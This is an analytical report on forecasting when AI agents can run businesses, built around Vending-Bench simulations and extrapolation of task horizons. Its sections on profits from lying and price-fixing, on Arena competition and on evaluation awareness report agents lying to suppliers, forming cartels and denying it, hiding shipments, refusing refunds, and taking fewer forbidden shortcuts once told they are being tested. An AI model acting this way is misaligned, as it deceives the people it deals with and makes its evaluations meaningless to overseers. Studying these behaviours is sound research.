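Simulated trading also tests whether running a business is one long task that ends at the first failure. If it is, an agent whose task horizon is much shorter than a year's work should rarely get through the year.

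### The first Vending-Bench

Backlund and Petersson (2025), the founders of Andon Labs, built *Vending-Bench*, a simulated vending-machine business, to see how long agents stay coherent. Each agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to operate the machine. It searches the web for wholesalers, orders by email and sets prices. The language model GPT-4o writes the wholesalers' replies, using real information about each company. A second agent stands in for the person who would fill the machine and collect the cash. A formula calculates each day's sales from the prices, the weekday, the season, the weather and the variety of products.

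Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages. A run ended early if the agent could not pay the fee for ten days in a row. For comparison, one person new to the task played for five hours through a chat window and reached day 67.

| Player | Mean net worth | Worst run | Mean days until sales stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 102 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 86 |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 | Still selling on day 67 |
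| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 35 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 8 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 65 |

On average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned far more than the person, but in its worst run it sold nothing. Net worth also overstates how well agents that hoard stock perform, because it counts unsold items at cost. Of the ten runs by Sonnet and o3-mini, only one ended with more cash than the initial $500. In the run with the highest net worth, Sonnet kept ordering new products instead of using what it had in storage.

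Most breakdowns began when the agent read a delivery date in a supplier's email and tried to stock the machine that morning, before the goods had arrived. It could have solved the problem by checking again later. In one run, Sonnet instead decided that the business had failed and closed it, then reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a financial crime. Haiku emailed a supplier every day threatening legal action, and cut the notice it gave from 30 days to, eventually, one second. After a similar mistake, o3-mini spent about 1,300 messages describing its actions instead of carrying them out.

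In the repair model's terms, these agents made a harmless error fatal by how they responded to it. They rarely recovered. In one recovery, Gemini 2.0 Flash declared its business dead, but hundreds of messages later it noticed the date on an old email and started selling again.

Lack of memory does not seem to have been the main problem, although each agent could see only the last 30,000 tokens of its history. Sonnet's memory was full after 51 days on average, but it kept making sales for another 51. Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped selling after 25 days, long before its memory filled up. Across nine models, the correlation between the day memory filled up and the day sales stopped was only 0.167. With so few models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.56 to 0.75, so a real link is still possible. Backlund and Petersson also found that GPT-4o mini did worse when they gave it a larger memory.

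Notes did not help much either. Sonnet wrote long daily summaries covering the stock, the sales and whether the day had been good or bad, but never reread them. An owner who wants to run a shop with a series of fresh agents needs each one to read its predecessors' notes.

### How long the half-life model says an agent should last

Comparing these runs with task horizons requires converting simulated days into human working time. The human player completed 67 days in five hours, or about four and a half minutes per simulated day. GPT-4o's 50% horizon on METR's suite was about five minutes, which is roughly one simulated day of the human's play.

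Under the half-life model, the average time to failure is 1.44 times the 50% horizon, or about a day and a half of trading for GPT-4o. In the simulation, GPT-4o's sales lasted 65 days on average, about forty times as long. Allowing for a domain offset would widen the gap, because a shorter horizon in commerce would predict an even earlier failure.

The half-life model is therefore badly wrong if we assume every failure ends the business, but it could still describe fatal errors alone. If GPT-4o made a serious mistake every day and a half and one in 40 was fatal, its sales would last about 65 days. This conversion is rough because a failed programming task differs from a failed order. Lasting 65 days is also a low standard, because GPT-4o lost a third of its money.

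The averages probably understate how long the better agents could have kept selling, because the message limit ended runs early. The person's 67 days are only how far they got in five hours.

The timing of failures does not suggest a constant hazard rate. Gemini 1.5 Flash kept selling for 15 days on average, but four of its five runs failed within a few days without selling anything, so the fifth must have lasted about 75 days. If the hazard rate were constant and the average 15 days, only about one experiment in 40 would have at least four of its five runs fail in the first five days. A more natural explanation is that the main difficulty was handling the first delivery, and an agent that managed it understood the business well enough to continue.

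However, the risk did not keep falling. All the models used their tools much less after about day 120. This was partly because some runs had already ended, but o3-mini also had long periods in which it only waited for the next day. A trial of a few weeks would reveal the early failures but not this later decline.

### Vending-Bench 2

In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, the agent again starts with $500 and pays $2 a day, but has to trade for a simulated year. Some suppliers try to exploit it by quoting unreasonable prices or switching the goods. Deliveries run late, trusted suppliers go out of business and customers demand refunds. The agent also gets better tools for notes and reminders. The score is the bank balance at the end of the year, averaged over five runs, so unsold stock no longer counts.

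An agent that did nothing would run out of money after 250 days. To last the year, an agent therefore has to trade, but it doesn't have to trade very well.

At the human player's pace in the first version, a year's work would take about 27 hours, and probably longer with hostile suppliers to haggle with. Under the half-life model, an agent with a five-hour horizon would have about a 2% chance of working 27 hours without a failure. Claude Opus 4.6, with its twelve-hour horizon, would have a 21% chance. If its five runs were independent, the chance of all five succeeding would be about 1 in 2,600.

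Andon Labs' leaderboard does not list bankruptcies, but its error margins in September 2026 show that none of the top ten models' 50 runs ended with an empty account. If one of a model's five runs had, the standard error of that model's average would be at least 25% of the average, and other common measures of spread would be larger still. None of the ten models had a margin above 19%.

Those runs add up to 18,250 simulated days without a fatal error. If all ten models had the same constant rate of fatal errors, we could be 95% confident that it was below one in about 6,000 days, which would give a model a better than 98% chance of lasting 90 days. The rate for an untested model could be much higher, because a model that often went bankrupt would not have reached the top ten. Grok 4.3, for example, averaged a balance of $35. All the runs also took place in the same simulated business, so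 they show that this business suits current agents but are weak evidence about other businesses. And a positive final balance doesn't show that an agent kept trading all year, since one that made $5,000 and then stopped would still have most of it at the end.

Balances have risen quickly. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged $574, a profit of $74. Gemini 3 Pro reached just under $5,500 and Opus 4.6 about $8,000, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with $15,515. By mid-November, Gemini 4 Carbon had overtaken it with $16,484, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026).

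These results are still modest compared with the roughly $63,000 that Andon Labs, quoted by Epoch AI, estimates a strong human strategy could make in the year. Gemini 4 Carbon's balance is about a quarter of that. But the $63,000 is only an estimate, and the only person known to have played either version did much worse. That player gained $344 in 67 days, or about $1,900 a year, in the first version, which had an easier market.

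The result therefore depends on the standard of success. All ten leading models would pass if they only had to have cash left at the end of the year. If the $63,000 estimate is right, none comes close to matching a good manager.

### Comparing balances with task horizons

If task horizons predict business performance, models with longer horizons should finish the simulations with more money. Few of the leading models can be compared directly, because their horizons are too long for version 1.1 of METR's suite to measure well. Where a measurement is missing, the table gives the horizon that the best model would have if horizons had doubled every four months since Opus 4.6.

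| Model | Month in 2026 | 50% horizon measured on METR's suite 1.1 | Horizon on a four-month trend | Vending-Bench 2 balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February | 12 hours | 12 hours | $8,018 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June | No robust estimate | 24 hours | $9,619 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | None | 29 hours | $11,182 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | None | 40 hours | $15,515 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November | None | 57 hours | $16,484 |

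From February to November, the projected horizon in the table grew almost fivefold, while the best balance only doubled. The balance rose by roughly $3,800 for each doubling of the horizon.

Andon Labs fits a straight line to the record balances, which rises by $822 a month. If records kept rising at that rate from Gemini 4 Carbon's result, they would take nearly five years to reach $63,000. If they instead kept doubling about every nine months, as they did from February to November, they would take less than a year and a half. There are too few records so far to favour either projection strongly. The straight line fits them well, with an R² of 0.95, but a close fit is easier to get because records can only go up.

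Newer models do not consistently make more money when the comparison includes those that set no record. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 made $9,235, less than the older Opus 5. Claude Fable 5.1, released between the two, made $5,422. Fable 5.2 came twelfth in November with $9,628, 20% more than Opus 4.6, a model nine months older. Over those months, Anthropic's models improved visibly on many other tests but little on this one.

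Some of this disorder is chance. Opus 5 leads Opus 4.7 by $245, but each result has an error margin of more than $1,000. Chance does not easily explain Fable 5.1's result, which was less than half that of Opus 5. Even a perfect match between horizons and balances would be weak evidence that one predicts the other, because almost every measure of AI ability has risen since 2025. A better test would compare models with different horizons that were released at about the same time.

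### From staying in business to making good deals

The profitable agents of 2026 differ from the bankrupt ones of early 2025 mainly in that they can keep going. The website Claude World, summarizing Andon Labs' post about Opus 4.6, makes the strong claim that coherence over thousands of tool calls is no longer the bottleneck and that negotiation matters more. According to Andon Labs' own page, the best models use their tools at a steady rate all year and buy at good prices, either by haggling or by finding better suppliers.

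Buying prices have a large effect on profit. Suppose a can of soda sells for $2.50 and a good negotiator pays $1.00 for it. An agent that pays 40% more earns $1.10 a can instead of $1.50, or 27% less, however reliably it restocks. According to 新智元, Fable 5.2 paid about 40% more for the same goods. It haggled weakly and placed orders too small for wholesale prices. GPT-5.1 had trusted its suppliers too much. It once paid a supplier before getting an order specification, and the supplier turned out to have gone out of business.

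This could explain why horizons and balances have become less closely related. A longer horizon helps an agent that would otherwise fail after a month, but once an agent can last the year, further improvement has to come from skills that software tasks barely exercise. The horizon would then work like a threshold, helping to predict when an agent can keep a simple business open but not how much the agent will earn.

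The evidence for a threshold is suggestive at best. Claude World is a second-hand source. Fable 5.2 also had trouble with its memory, so coherence still matters for some recent models. Finding good suppliers may itself require a long task horizon, because the agent has to compare offers over months and remember which suppliers cheated it. But GPT-6 Sol reached 93% of Astra's balance at $104 a run, compared with $810 for Astra, which suggests that much of the extra ability in the most expensive models goes unused here.

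### Competition in the Arena

Vending-Bench Arena puts several agents' vending machines at the same location. The agents can email each other, trade or start a price war, and each gets its own score. In four games in September, GPT-6 Sol averaged $10,530, Opus 5.5 $8,094 and Grok 4.7 $7,930. All three had earned more when they played alone, with $14,428, $9,235 and $10,537 respectively.

Single-player and Arena balances cannot share a trend line, because an Arena balance depends on the rivals. An agent could earn more against weak competitors without having improved. The two are also easy to mix up. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports Opus 5's single-player balance, $11,182, as its average in a competition with GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3.

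Competition also changes how agents behave. In that contest, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it. Opus 4.6 had earlier organized a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. Futurism reports that it also sent competitors to expensive suppliers, denied doing so months later, and sold chocolate bars at a large markup to rivals that had run short. Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its games. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and refused each time.

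A profit forecast for one shop may not hold for many. If capable agents run every vending machine on a street, each competes with rivals as good at buying and pricing as it is. In the Arena, GPT-6 Sol's average was 27% lower than when it ran alone, even though it won three of the four games.

### Other simulated companies

A vending machine is a very simple business, and several research groups have simulated harder ones. *CEO-Bench* (2026) simulates a start-up for 500 days. The agent sets prices, marketing and budgets by writing Python code, and has to work out from noisy databases why customers are leaving. The strongest agents write programs that forecast cancellations and future cash under different scenarios, but current models struggle to combine long-term planning, information gathering and adaptation.

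This task should suit agents with long software horizons, since much of the work is programming. They still struggle, which suggests that running a company is difficult even when an agent can do everything through code. It is hard to say how difficult without knowing how a competent person would do in the same 500 days.

*CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) simulates 90 days, matching the three months used in the kitchenware example. Six agents run the farmers, roasters and retailers in a coffee supply chain, each trying to maximize its own net income. Claude Sonnet 5.5 earned the most, closely followed by GPT-6 Astra. But Astra had beaten every Claude model on the September leaderboard of Vending-Bench 2 by more than $4,000, so the model that earns the most in one simulation may not do so in another.

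Sugiura and colleagues, of Sakana AI and the accounting firm KPMG AZSA, also test whether agents inflate their figures when they have performance targets. This matters because an absent owner may have only the agent's accounts to rely on. Vending-Bench avoids the problem by reading the bank balance directly.

Two other simulations use commercial data to make trading more realistic. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) draws on data from the Chinese shopping platforms Taobao and Tmall, and has an agent run several online stores at once for a year. *Business Arena* (2026) builds a marketplace from real data and examines which opportunities an agent had and which decisions took advantage of them. It describes the earlier vending machine simulation as a narrower commercial workflow.

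This kind of diagnosis could fill a large gap in Vending-Bench. A final balance of $9,000 could come from a good manager who had one bad month or a mediocre one who was never in danger. A log of missed opportunities would distinguish the two, and would show whether agents with longer task horizons make fewer costly mistakes or only fewer trivial ones.

Some developers also try to remove luck. *YC-Bench* (2026) is deterministic, so identical decisions lead to identical results. In E-Commerce Bench, suppliers negotiate by fixed rules and a language model varies only the wording of their replies. This reduces the number of runs needed to tell two agents apart, but an agent's results on one fixed set of events are weak evidence of how it would handle a different year. A forecaster would want many different simulated businesses, each with measured human working time, to test whether survival falls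 with length as the survival curves predict.

### Simulated customers are easier than real ones

In the first Vending-Bench, each product has a reference price, a base level of sales and an elasticity, which determines how strongly sales respond to price. If the elasticity is 2, raising the price 10% above the reference cuts sales by 20%. Let R be the reference price, e the elasticity and c the wholesale cost. Ignoring the limits on stock and the other products, the most profitable price is

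(c + R + R/e) / 2

For a drink with a reference price of $2, an elasticity of 2 and a wholesale cost of $1, this gives a price of $2. An agent can estimate the reference price and elasticity by trying a few prices on similar days. Demand at a real shop follows no stable formula, because customers remember last week's discount or a new café opens next door, so the price that worked in May may fail in October.

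Simulated customers may demand refunds, but they also do not conspire or forge board minutes, as the Wall Street Journal's reporters did. The agent that restocks the simulated machine does not resign or arrive late.

These omissions may partly explain the contrast with Andon Market, which was using up its cash. The simulated machine's fee is larger relative to its starting money than the shop's rent. But the real shop also had to pay wages, get permits, buy fittings and choose far more stock, so the comparison does not show that simulation alone makes agents look good. Still, profitable simulated years do not guarantee that an agent can run a real shop at a profit.

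### Agents that know they are in a test

Fable 5.2 recognized the simulation and remembered the paper about it, including the elasticities, reference prices and base sales. According to 新智元, it treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and a customer's complaint as an exam question, and suspected that its trading partners were fake. It was partly right, since Andon Labs warns of dishonest suppliers and sudden refund demands in its description of the test.

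Knowing the formula could have given the model an unfair advantage, but it finished twelfth, perhaps because suspicion made it reluctant to place large orders. Andon Labs said this caution explained only part of the poor result. A simulated balance can therefore be too low as well as too high, and nobody has measured which effect is larger. Researchers could test this by changing the demand formula and the typical events, then checking whether models that know the paper lose or gain more than others.

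Knowing that it is being tested also affects how an agent behaves. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an experiment outside Vending-Bench that added one sentence telling the agent its environment was part of a benchmark measuring behaviour. The share of runs in which Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut fell from 34% to 7%. For Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and covers a single environment, and its author calls it tentative. If the effect is general, good behaviour in an obvious simulation is weak evidence of how the same agent would treat real customers.

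Anthropic's own checks suggest that such awareness is becoming more common. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites the company's finding that awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice in 43% of its audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 32% for Opus 5. But cheema complains that Anthropic says little about whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

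### Profits from lying and price-fixing

Agents in Vending-Bench 2 are told that their evaluation depends solely on their final bank balance, and some respond by cheating. Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that these were its previous distributor's prices. In another run, it was paying $1.35 for a can of soda but claimed to be paying $1.00, a discount it had asked for and been refused. The new supplier matched the false price.

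Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the agent had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made the number up. By this standard, GPT-6 Sol also lied to suppliers. It kept goods it had not paid for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. Grok 4.7 refused most refunds, and its notes included a policy of hiding duplicate shipments.

An agent might not make such profits in a real business. A wholesaler can phone a competitor to check a quote, a customer denied a refund can complain to the card company, and price-fixing can lead to prosecution. The simulation also ends on a known date, so an agent loses nothing by ruining its reputation in the last month. A test that continued for another year, or deducted the likely cost of fines and lost suppliers, would give a more useful figure.

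A model can get a high score without being dishonest. GPT-6 Astra had the highest balance in September, and Andon Labs reports that it never lied. The evidence from Anthropic's models is less reassuring. The title of *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* describes better alignment and worse performance, but that model's reasons for refusing to cheat were mostly practical. It declined to fix prices because doing so was risky and probably against the rules, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.5 had refused on ethical grounds.

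One defence of these agents is that deceiving a simulated supplier is like bluffing in the board game Diplomacy, which an honest player may do if they can tell the game from reality. Opus 4.8 sometimes excused its misconduct this way, on the grounds that it was in a simulation. The defence becomes dangerous if agents often misjudge whether they are in one. Fable 5.2 suspected tricks all year, and an agent that was equally suspicious in a real shop might treat its suppliers and customers as part of a game.

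## Dates that follow from each set of assumptions

The starting horizon, the growth rate, the required reliability and the gap between software and commerce combine into one formula for the date on which agents reach a given standard:

date = t0 + D × log2(R × F / H0)

H0 is the 50% horizon on the starting date t0, D is the doubling time, and F is the domain offset. R is the 50% horizon an agent needs to complete the work with the desired probability. The logarithm is the number of doublings still needed, and multiplying it by D gives the time they will take.

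For a 50% chance of completing a one-month software task, R is 167 hours and F is 1. The horizon has to grow 13.9-fold from 12 hours, which is 3.8 doublings. At four months per doubling, that takes about 15 months, so a horizon of 12 hours on February 5, 2026 would reach 167 hours in May 2027.

The formula produces a date even from bad numbers. The dates below are conditional on their assumptions and are not predictions. None comes with a probability that its assumptions are true.

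### Why the calculation starts with Claude Opus 4.6

Opus 4.6 is the last model for which METR, using its version 1.1 suite, gave both a central estimate and an upper limit for the task horizon. METR could give only a lower bound of 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

The 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 is still a shaky starting point. Lee quotes David Rein of METR, who wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The estimate was twice that for the previous leader, GPT-5.2, released only two months earlier, and Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration could be real or a statistical artifact. If the estimate is too high, every date calculated from it is too early. At four months per doubling, starting from the lower end of the confidence interval (5.3 hours) would delay all the dates by nearly five months, and starting from the upper end (66 hours) would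 bring them forward by ten.

METR's November update gives a later starting point. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information's report that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If a work week is 40 hours and the figure applies to Astra's release in early September 2026, Astra lies almost exactly on a trend that starts at Opus 4.6 and doubles every four months.

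Starting from Astra would therefore hardly change the dates for a four-month doubling time. It would bring the dates for faster and slower doubling times closer together, because fewer doublings remain. The date for a 50% chance of completing a month-long task would move from January to March 2027 with an 89-day doubling time, and from April 2028 to November 2027 with a seven-month doubling time.

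Opus 4.6 remains the better base for now, because the figure for Astra is rounded, second-hand and from the new suite by Kinniment and colleagues. The survival curves and domain offsets used here come from comparisons with METR's older suites, so combining them with a horizon from a different mix of tasks could introduce an error of unknown size.

### The dates for one month of work

The table treats one work month as a single task. It uses doubling times of 89 days (METR's figure for models since 2024), four months (the best fit to several measures), and seven months (the long-run trend). The required horizons come from the survival curves, with k set to 0.6 in the Weibull rows.

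| Standard | Doublings needed | D = 89 days | D = 4 months | D = 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success, any curve | 3.8 | January 2027 | May 2027 | April 2028 |
| 80%, half-life | 5.4 | June 2027 | November 2027 | April 2029 |
| 80%, Weibull | 6.5 | September 2027 | April 2028 | November 2029 |
| 99%, half-life | 9.9 | July 2028 | May 2029 | November 2031 |
| 99%, Weibull | 14.0 | July 2029 | October 2030 | April 2034 |
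| 50%, offset of 100 | 10.4 | August 2028 | July 2029 | March 2032 |
| 99%, half-life, offset of 100 | 16.6 | February 2030 | August 2031 | October 2035 |
| 99%, Weibull, offset of 100 | 20.6 | February 2031 | December 2032 | February 2038 |

The dates span 11 years, even though every row uses the same starting model and the same amount of work. The seven-month doubling time is rounded from the 207 days that Kwa and colleagues measured, which is about six days shorter. Using 207 days moves the 99% half-life date from November to September 2031.

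Under the half-life model, raising the required success rate from 50% to 99% takes 6.1 more doublings of the task horizon. Moving from programming to a field where horizons are 100 times shorter takes 6.6. Agents would therefore reach 99% success on a month of programming at about the same time as 50% success on a month of work in that field.

Requiring three months of work instead of one adds 1.6 doublings to every row. This makes the dates about five months later in the 89-day column, six in the four-month column and 11 in the seven-month column.

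The 99% Weibull rows are the least trustworthy because they require a horizon of nearly a century of one person's work, far beyond any available data. They also apply to a randomly chosen task. Within a single business, Zhao's tentative estimate lowers the required horizon to about 1,600 hours. If its horizon doubled every four months, an agent that started with a 12-hour horizon in that business would reach 1,600 hours in June 2028, more than two years before the Weibull date.

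### Which assumption moves the date most

If the half-life model holds and task horizons double every four months, an agent will be able to complete a month's work with 80% reliability in January 2029. This assumes a field where its horizon is a tenth as long as in software. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Earlier date | Later date | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
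| Doubling time | 89 days: March 2028 | 7 months: March 2031 | 36 months |
| Domain offset | 1: November 2027 | 100: February 2030 | 27 months |
| Required success rate | 50%: June 2028 | 99%: July 2030 | 24 months |
| Starting horizon | 66 hours: March 2028 | 5.3 hours: May 2029 | 15 months |
| Length of the work | 1 month: January 2029 | 1 year: March 2030 | 14 months |
| Survival curve | Half-life: January 2029 | Weibull: May 2029 | 4 months |

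The doubling time matters most here, but only because the goal is nearly nine doublings away. Each doubling takes about four months longer at the slow rate than at the fast one, so the gap between the two forecasts grows with the number of doublings. For an even chance at a month-long software task, the two rates give dates only 15 months apart, and not knowing the offset would add more uncertainty than that. The doubling time becomes the larger source of uncertainty once the goal is more than about six and a half doublings away. In the last row of the main table, it accounts for seven years of uncertainty.

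The choice of survival curve makes little difference to the date at an 80% success rate, but moves it by 16 months at 99%. So an owner who can accept one failure in five doesn't need to know which curve is right.

These dates all assume a constant doubling time. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the last row moves from December 2032 to January 2029, while the first moves only from May 2027 to March 2027. The horizon would become infinite in June 2029, so every row falls before then. The disputes about reliability and offsets matter much less if growth accelerates, because even very long required horizons arrive soon after short ones.

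Slower growth outside software moves the date later. With an offset of ten and horizons in commerce that double every 20 months, the rate METR found for Tesla's driver-assistance system, agents reach an even chance of completing a month's work in December 2037. With the same offset and a four-month doubling time, they reach it in June 2028. The two dates are nine and a half years apart, and changing the offset from ten to any other value between one and 100 would move either date by less than that.

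### If the work splits into short tasks

If the longest task in running a shop takes an hour, an agent needs only a one-hour horizon to have a 50% chance of completing it. The logarithm is then negative, and the formula gives a date in late 2024. Under the half-life model, 99% reliability on one-hour tasks requires a 69-hour horizon. Agents would reach that in December 2026 if horizons doubled every four months and commerce were no harder than software.

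A 99% success rate on each task does not guarantee that a shop stays open. The kitchenware shop had 130 hours of routine work a month, or 390 over three months. If every hour were a separate task, the agent would fail about four of them and have only a 2% chance of failing none. The shop's survival would therefore depend on how much harm those failures caused.

A forecaster cannot get a date for this case from the horizon trend alone. The business's chance of survival depends on how often the agent makes fatal errors, and METR's pass-or-fail scores do not measure that rate. The forecaster also has to assume what the current rate is and how quickly it falls. The table is based on the assumption that the rate halves each time the horizon doubles.

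| Fatal errors today | Chance of surviving 90 days now | Wait for 99%, if the rate halves every 4 months | Wait for 99%, if it halves every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in 2,000 days | 96% | 9 months | 15 months |
| One in 200 days | 64% | 22 months | 38 months |
| One in 20 days | 1% | 35 months | 62 months |

Nobody has measured the current rate in a real shop, so any row could be right. The link between the two rates is also a guess. As agents improve, the errors that remain may be harder to repair, and a dishonest customer can exploit one weakness to rob the shop repeatedly. If the rate of fatal errors stopped falling at one in 200 days, the shop would never reach 99%, however long the software horizon became.

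In the simulated vending business, the date has already passed. If the ten leading models all share one constant failure rate, their runs imply a better than 98% chance of lasting 90 days. Axel Backlund of Andon Labs said in *Reality*, an episode of the podcast Latent Space, that models now "survive the full year all the time".

### Published forecasts for software and research

Most published forecasts are about tasks, not companies. The best documented is by Kwa and colleagues, whose central estimate for when AI could do a one-month software task is mid-2029. Their introduction gives a range of mid-2028 to mid-2031, but their discussion gives an 80% interval that ends a year earlier, in mid-2030. They calculated how much the date would shift with different tasks, runs, models and human timings. The calculation leaves out changes in the trend and differences between test tasks and real work,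 which they think account for most of the uncertainty.

The formula's slow case puts the same event in April 2028, over a year before their central estimate, because it starts from Opus 4.6, which was about 1.8 doublings ahead of the long-run trend. At seven months per doubling, that lead is almost 13 months.

AI Digest's *A new Moore's Law for AI agents*, last updated in March 2026, illustrates how quickly the slow trend became outdated. It extrapolates a seven-month doubling time to one-day tasks in 2027, one-week tasks in 2028 and one-month tasks in 2029, but also reports that agents can already do coding tasks that take people over 14 hours. Its extrapolation of the faster trend reaches one-month tasks in 2027.

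Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that, if the trend holds, AI systems could in 2027 do tasks that take a person weeks. A September 2026 paper by more than 20 researchers, covered by the magazine Exame, mentions tentative extrapolations in which AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. According to Naam, in the AI Futures Project's fast scenario, by the end of 2027 agents could complete software tasks more than a year long.

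The formula can reproduce each of these dates, or come close, with a suitable choice of assumptions.

| Forecast | Event | Published date | Closest case in the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues | Even chance at a one-month software task | Mid-2028 to mid-2030 or mid-2031 | April 2028, doubling every 7 months |
| AI Digest | One-month coding tasks | 2029, or 2027 on the faster trend | April 2028, or May 2027 if doubling every 4 months |
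| Anthropic | Tasks that take a person weeks | 2027 | January 2027 for an even chance at 80 hours, doubling every 4 months |
| Paper by more than 20 researchers | Automation of months-long research projects | Mid-2028 | June 2028 for 80% success at three months' work, half-life model, doubling every 4 months |
| AI Futures Project, fast scenario | Software tasks of more than a year | End of 2027 | November 2027 for an even chance at 12 work months, doubling every 89 days |

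Most of these forecasts extrapolate the same METR measurements, so the matches are not independent support for the formula. They do show the assumptions behind each forecast. For example, predicting year-long tasks by the end of 2027 requires METR's fastest doubling time and a 50% success rate, and the result applies only to software.

### Forecasts about companies run by AI

A few forecasters have addressed businesses directly. *Predictions on AI (2026–2060)* (Ren and Khoja, December 2025) gives a 65% chance that by the end of 2028, AI systems will be primarily responsible for running a successful company with at least ten human employees and over $10 million in annual revenue. The company must depend on lasting relationships with business partners, which excludes app developers and social media platforms. An owner's credible statement that AI makes most day-to-day decisions, in a role equivalent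 to a chief executive's, would be enough evidence that AI runs the company.

This event is harder to reach than unsupervised operation of a shop because the company has to be much larger than Andon Market and its owner has to trust an AI with it, however capable agents are. But the AI needs to make only "most" of the decisions, which makes the event easier, since an owner who overruled it once a month could still report a success. Ren and Khoja also give a 75% chance that AIs will fully operate a $100 billion company by the end of 2035. That is close to a strict definition, because the company would have to lose little or nothing if it fired all its people.

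One of their other predictions has already come true. They gave a 90% chance that agents would succeed at eight-hour software tasks half the time by the end of March 2027, and METR's central estimate for Opus 4.6 passed that level about five weeks after they published. Their dates for software were, if anything, too late, but it is uncertain whether the same is true for companies.

Forecasters on the website Metaculus expected a much longer wait. They were answering a question by will_aldred (2024) about when large companies will first have an AI as their acknowledged chief executive. In late 2025, the community's estimate, based on forecasts from only 18 people, was August 2050 for a company worth $1 billion and June 2065 for one worth $1 trillion.

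In another Metaculus question, closer to retail, Spirit59 asked whether an AI could start with $100,000 and make $1 million through an online retail platform within a few months, before 2030. Fifty-seven forecasters put the chance at 13% in about September 2024, before METR had published its trend. Andon Market opened with the same sum and had $61,186 left after five months. But a tenfold return in a few months is far more than an owner would expect from a competent shopkeeper, so an agent could manage a business well for years without meeting this standard.

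A one-person billion-dollar company still has a person in charge, who may correct the agents all day, so forecasts of such companies are not forecasts of when agents can run a business unsupervised. In April 2025, traders on the play-money market *Will there be a billion-dollar company with only one person by 2040?* put the chance at 37%. Ren and Khoja give 70% to a similar event by the end of 2029, but they require only a valuation of $1 billion, whereas the market's description asks for a publicly traded company.

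In *Looking back from 2041*, a scenario on the Effective Altruism Forum, the first corporations with no human workers appear in 2032. It describes them as "mostly gimmicks" whose human boards do some of the work of managers, so they would not count as unsupervised under a strict definition.

The founders of Andon Labs have more experience with AI-run shops than any of these forecasters, but they give no future date. The company's *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) described its agents as "clearly not ready for managing businesses by themselves". None had made a meaningful profit, despite regular help from staff. In June 2026, the hosts of Latent Space asked when people would let agents run businesses for money. Backlund, one of the founders, answered that this was already possible with some additional tools, in kinds of commerce where most attempts fail, whether run by humans or agents.

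Petersson called the businesses that agents could run today "sloppy". When the company told its office agent to make a small sum of money, the agent signed up on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit both as a worker and as a customer, looking for a price difference to exploit. It also started a design studio and tried to sell simple graphics for $100. He thinks the more interesting question is when agents can start a business that provides real value to people.

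### Disagreements about growth

thezvi reads METR's study of Anthropic as a sign that horizons could soon grow much faster. By a naive extrapolation, he writes, AI may be less than a year from fully taking over its own improvement.

If the whole field had sped up as much as METR estimates for Anthropic, horizons would double every two months. The models released so far have improved more slowly than that. Starting from Opus 4.6, the horizon would have reached a work month in late September 2026, but the best models in METR's November update were at about a work week. Anthropic's unreleased models may be further along, and the speed-up may have started too recently to show in the average. Anthropic employees estimated in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, but METR considered those answers very weak evidence, according to Infobae.

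New measurements can settle much of this disagreement within a year. Starting from Astra's 40 hours in September 2026, the horizon would reach about 130 hours a year later if it doubles every seven months, 320 hours if it doubles every four, and 2,560 hours if it doubles every two. These forecasts are far enough apart to distinguish even with large measurement errors, as long as the new suite has tasks of these lengths.

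### Disagreements about the move to commerce

Even if all of METR's measurements are right, AI-run shops could arrive much later, because success at software may not carry over to other work. At four months per doubling, the 33- to 41-fold gap that Naam found on real research work delays every date by 20 or 21 months. He concedes that exponential growth makes up for even a 100-fold gap in seven doublings. But he also argues that the gap is widening, in which case adding a fixed delay would not be enough.

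OpenAI's own success rates give later dates. The curve fitted to them earlier has a 50% horizon of 2 hours 10 minutes in October 2026 and a doubling time of five months. Extrapolated, it reaches a work month in about May 2029, two years after the date that a four-month doubling time gives for METR's tasks. The 80% horizon grew so slowly that, extrapolated the same way, it reaches a work month in about 2041. Two points are too few to support either a forecast that far ahead or the assumption that the 80% horizon on real work grows as fast as it does on METR's tasks.

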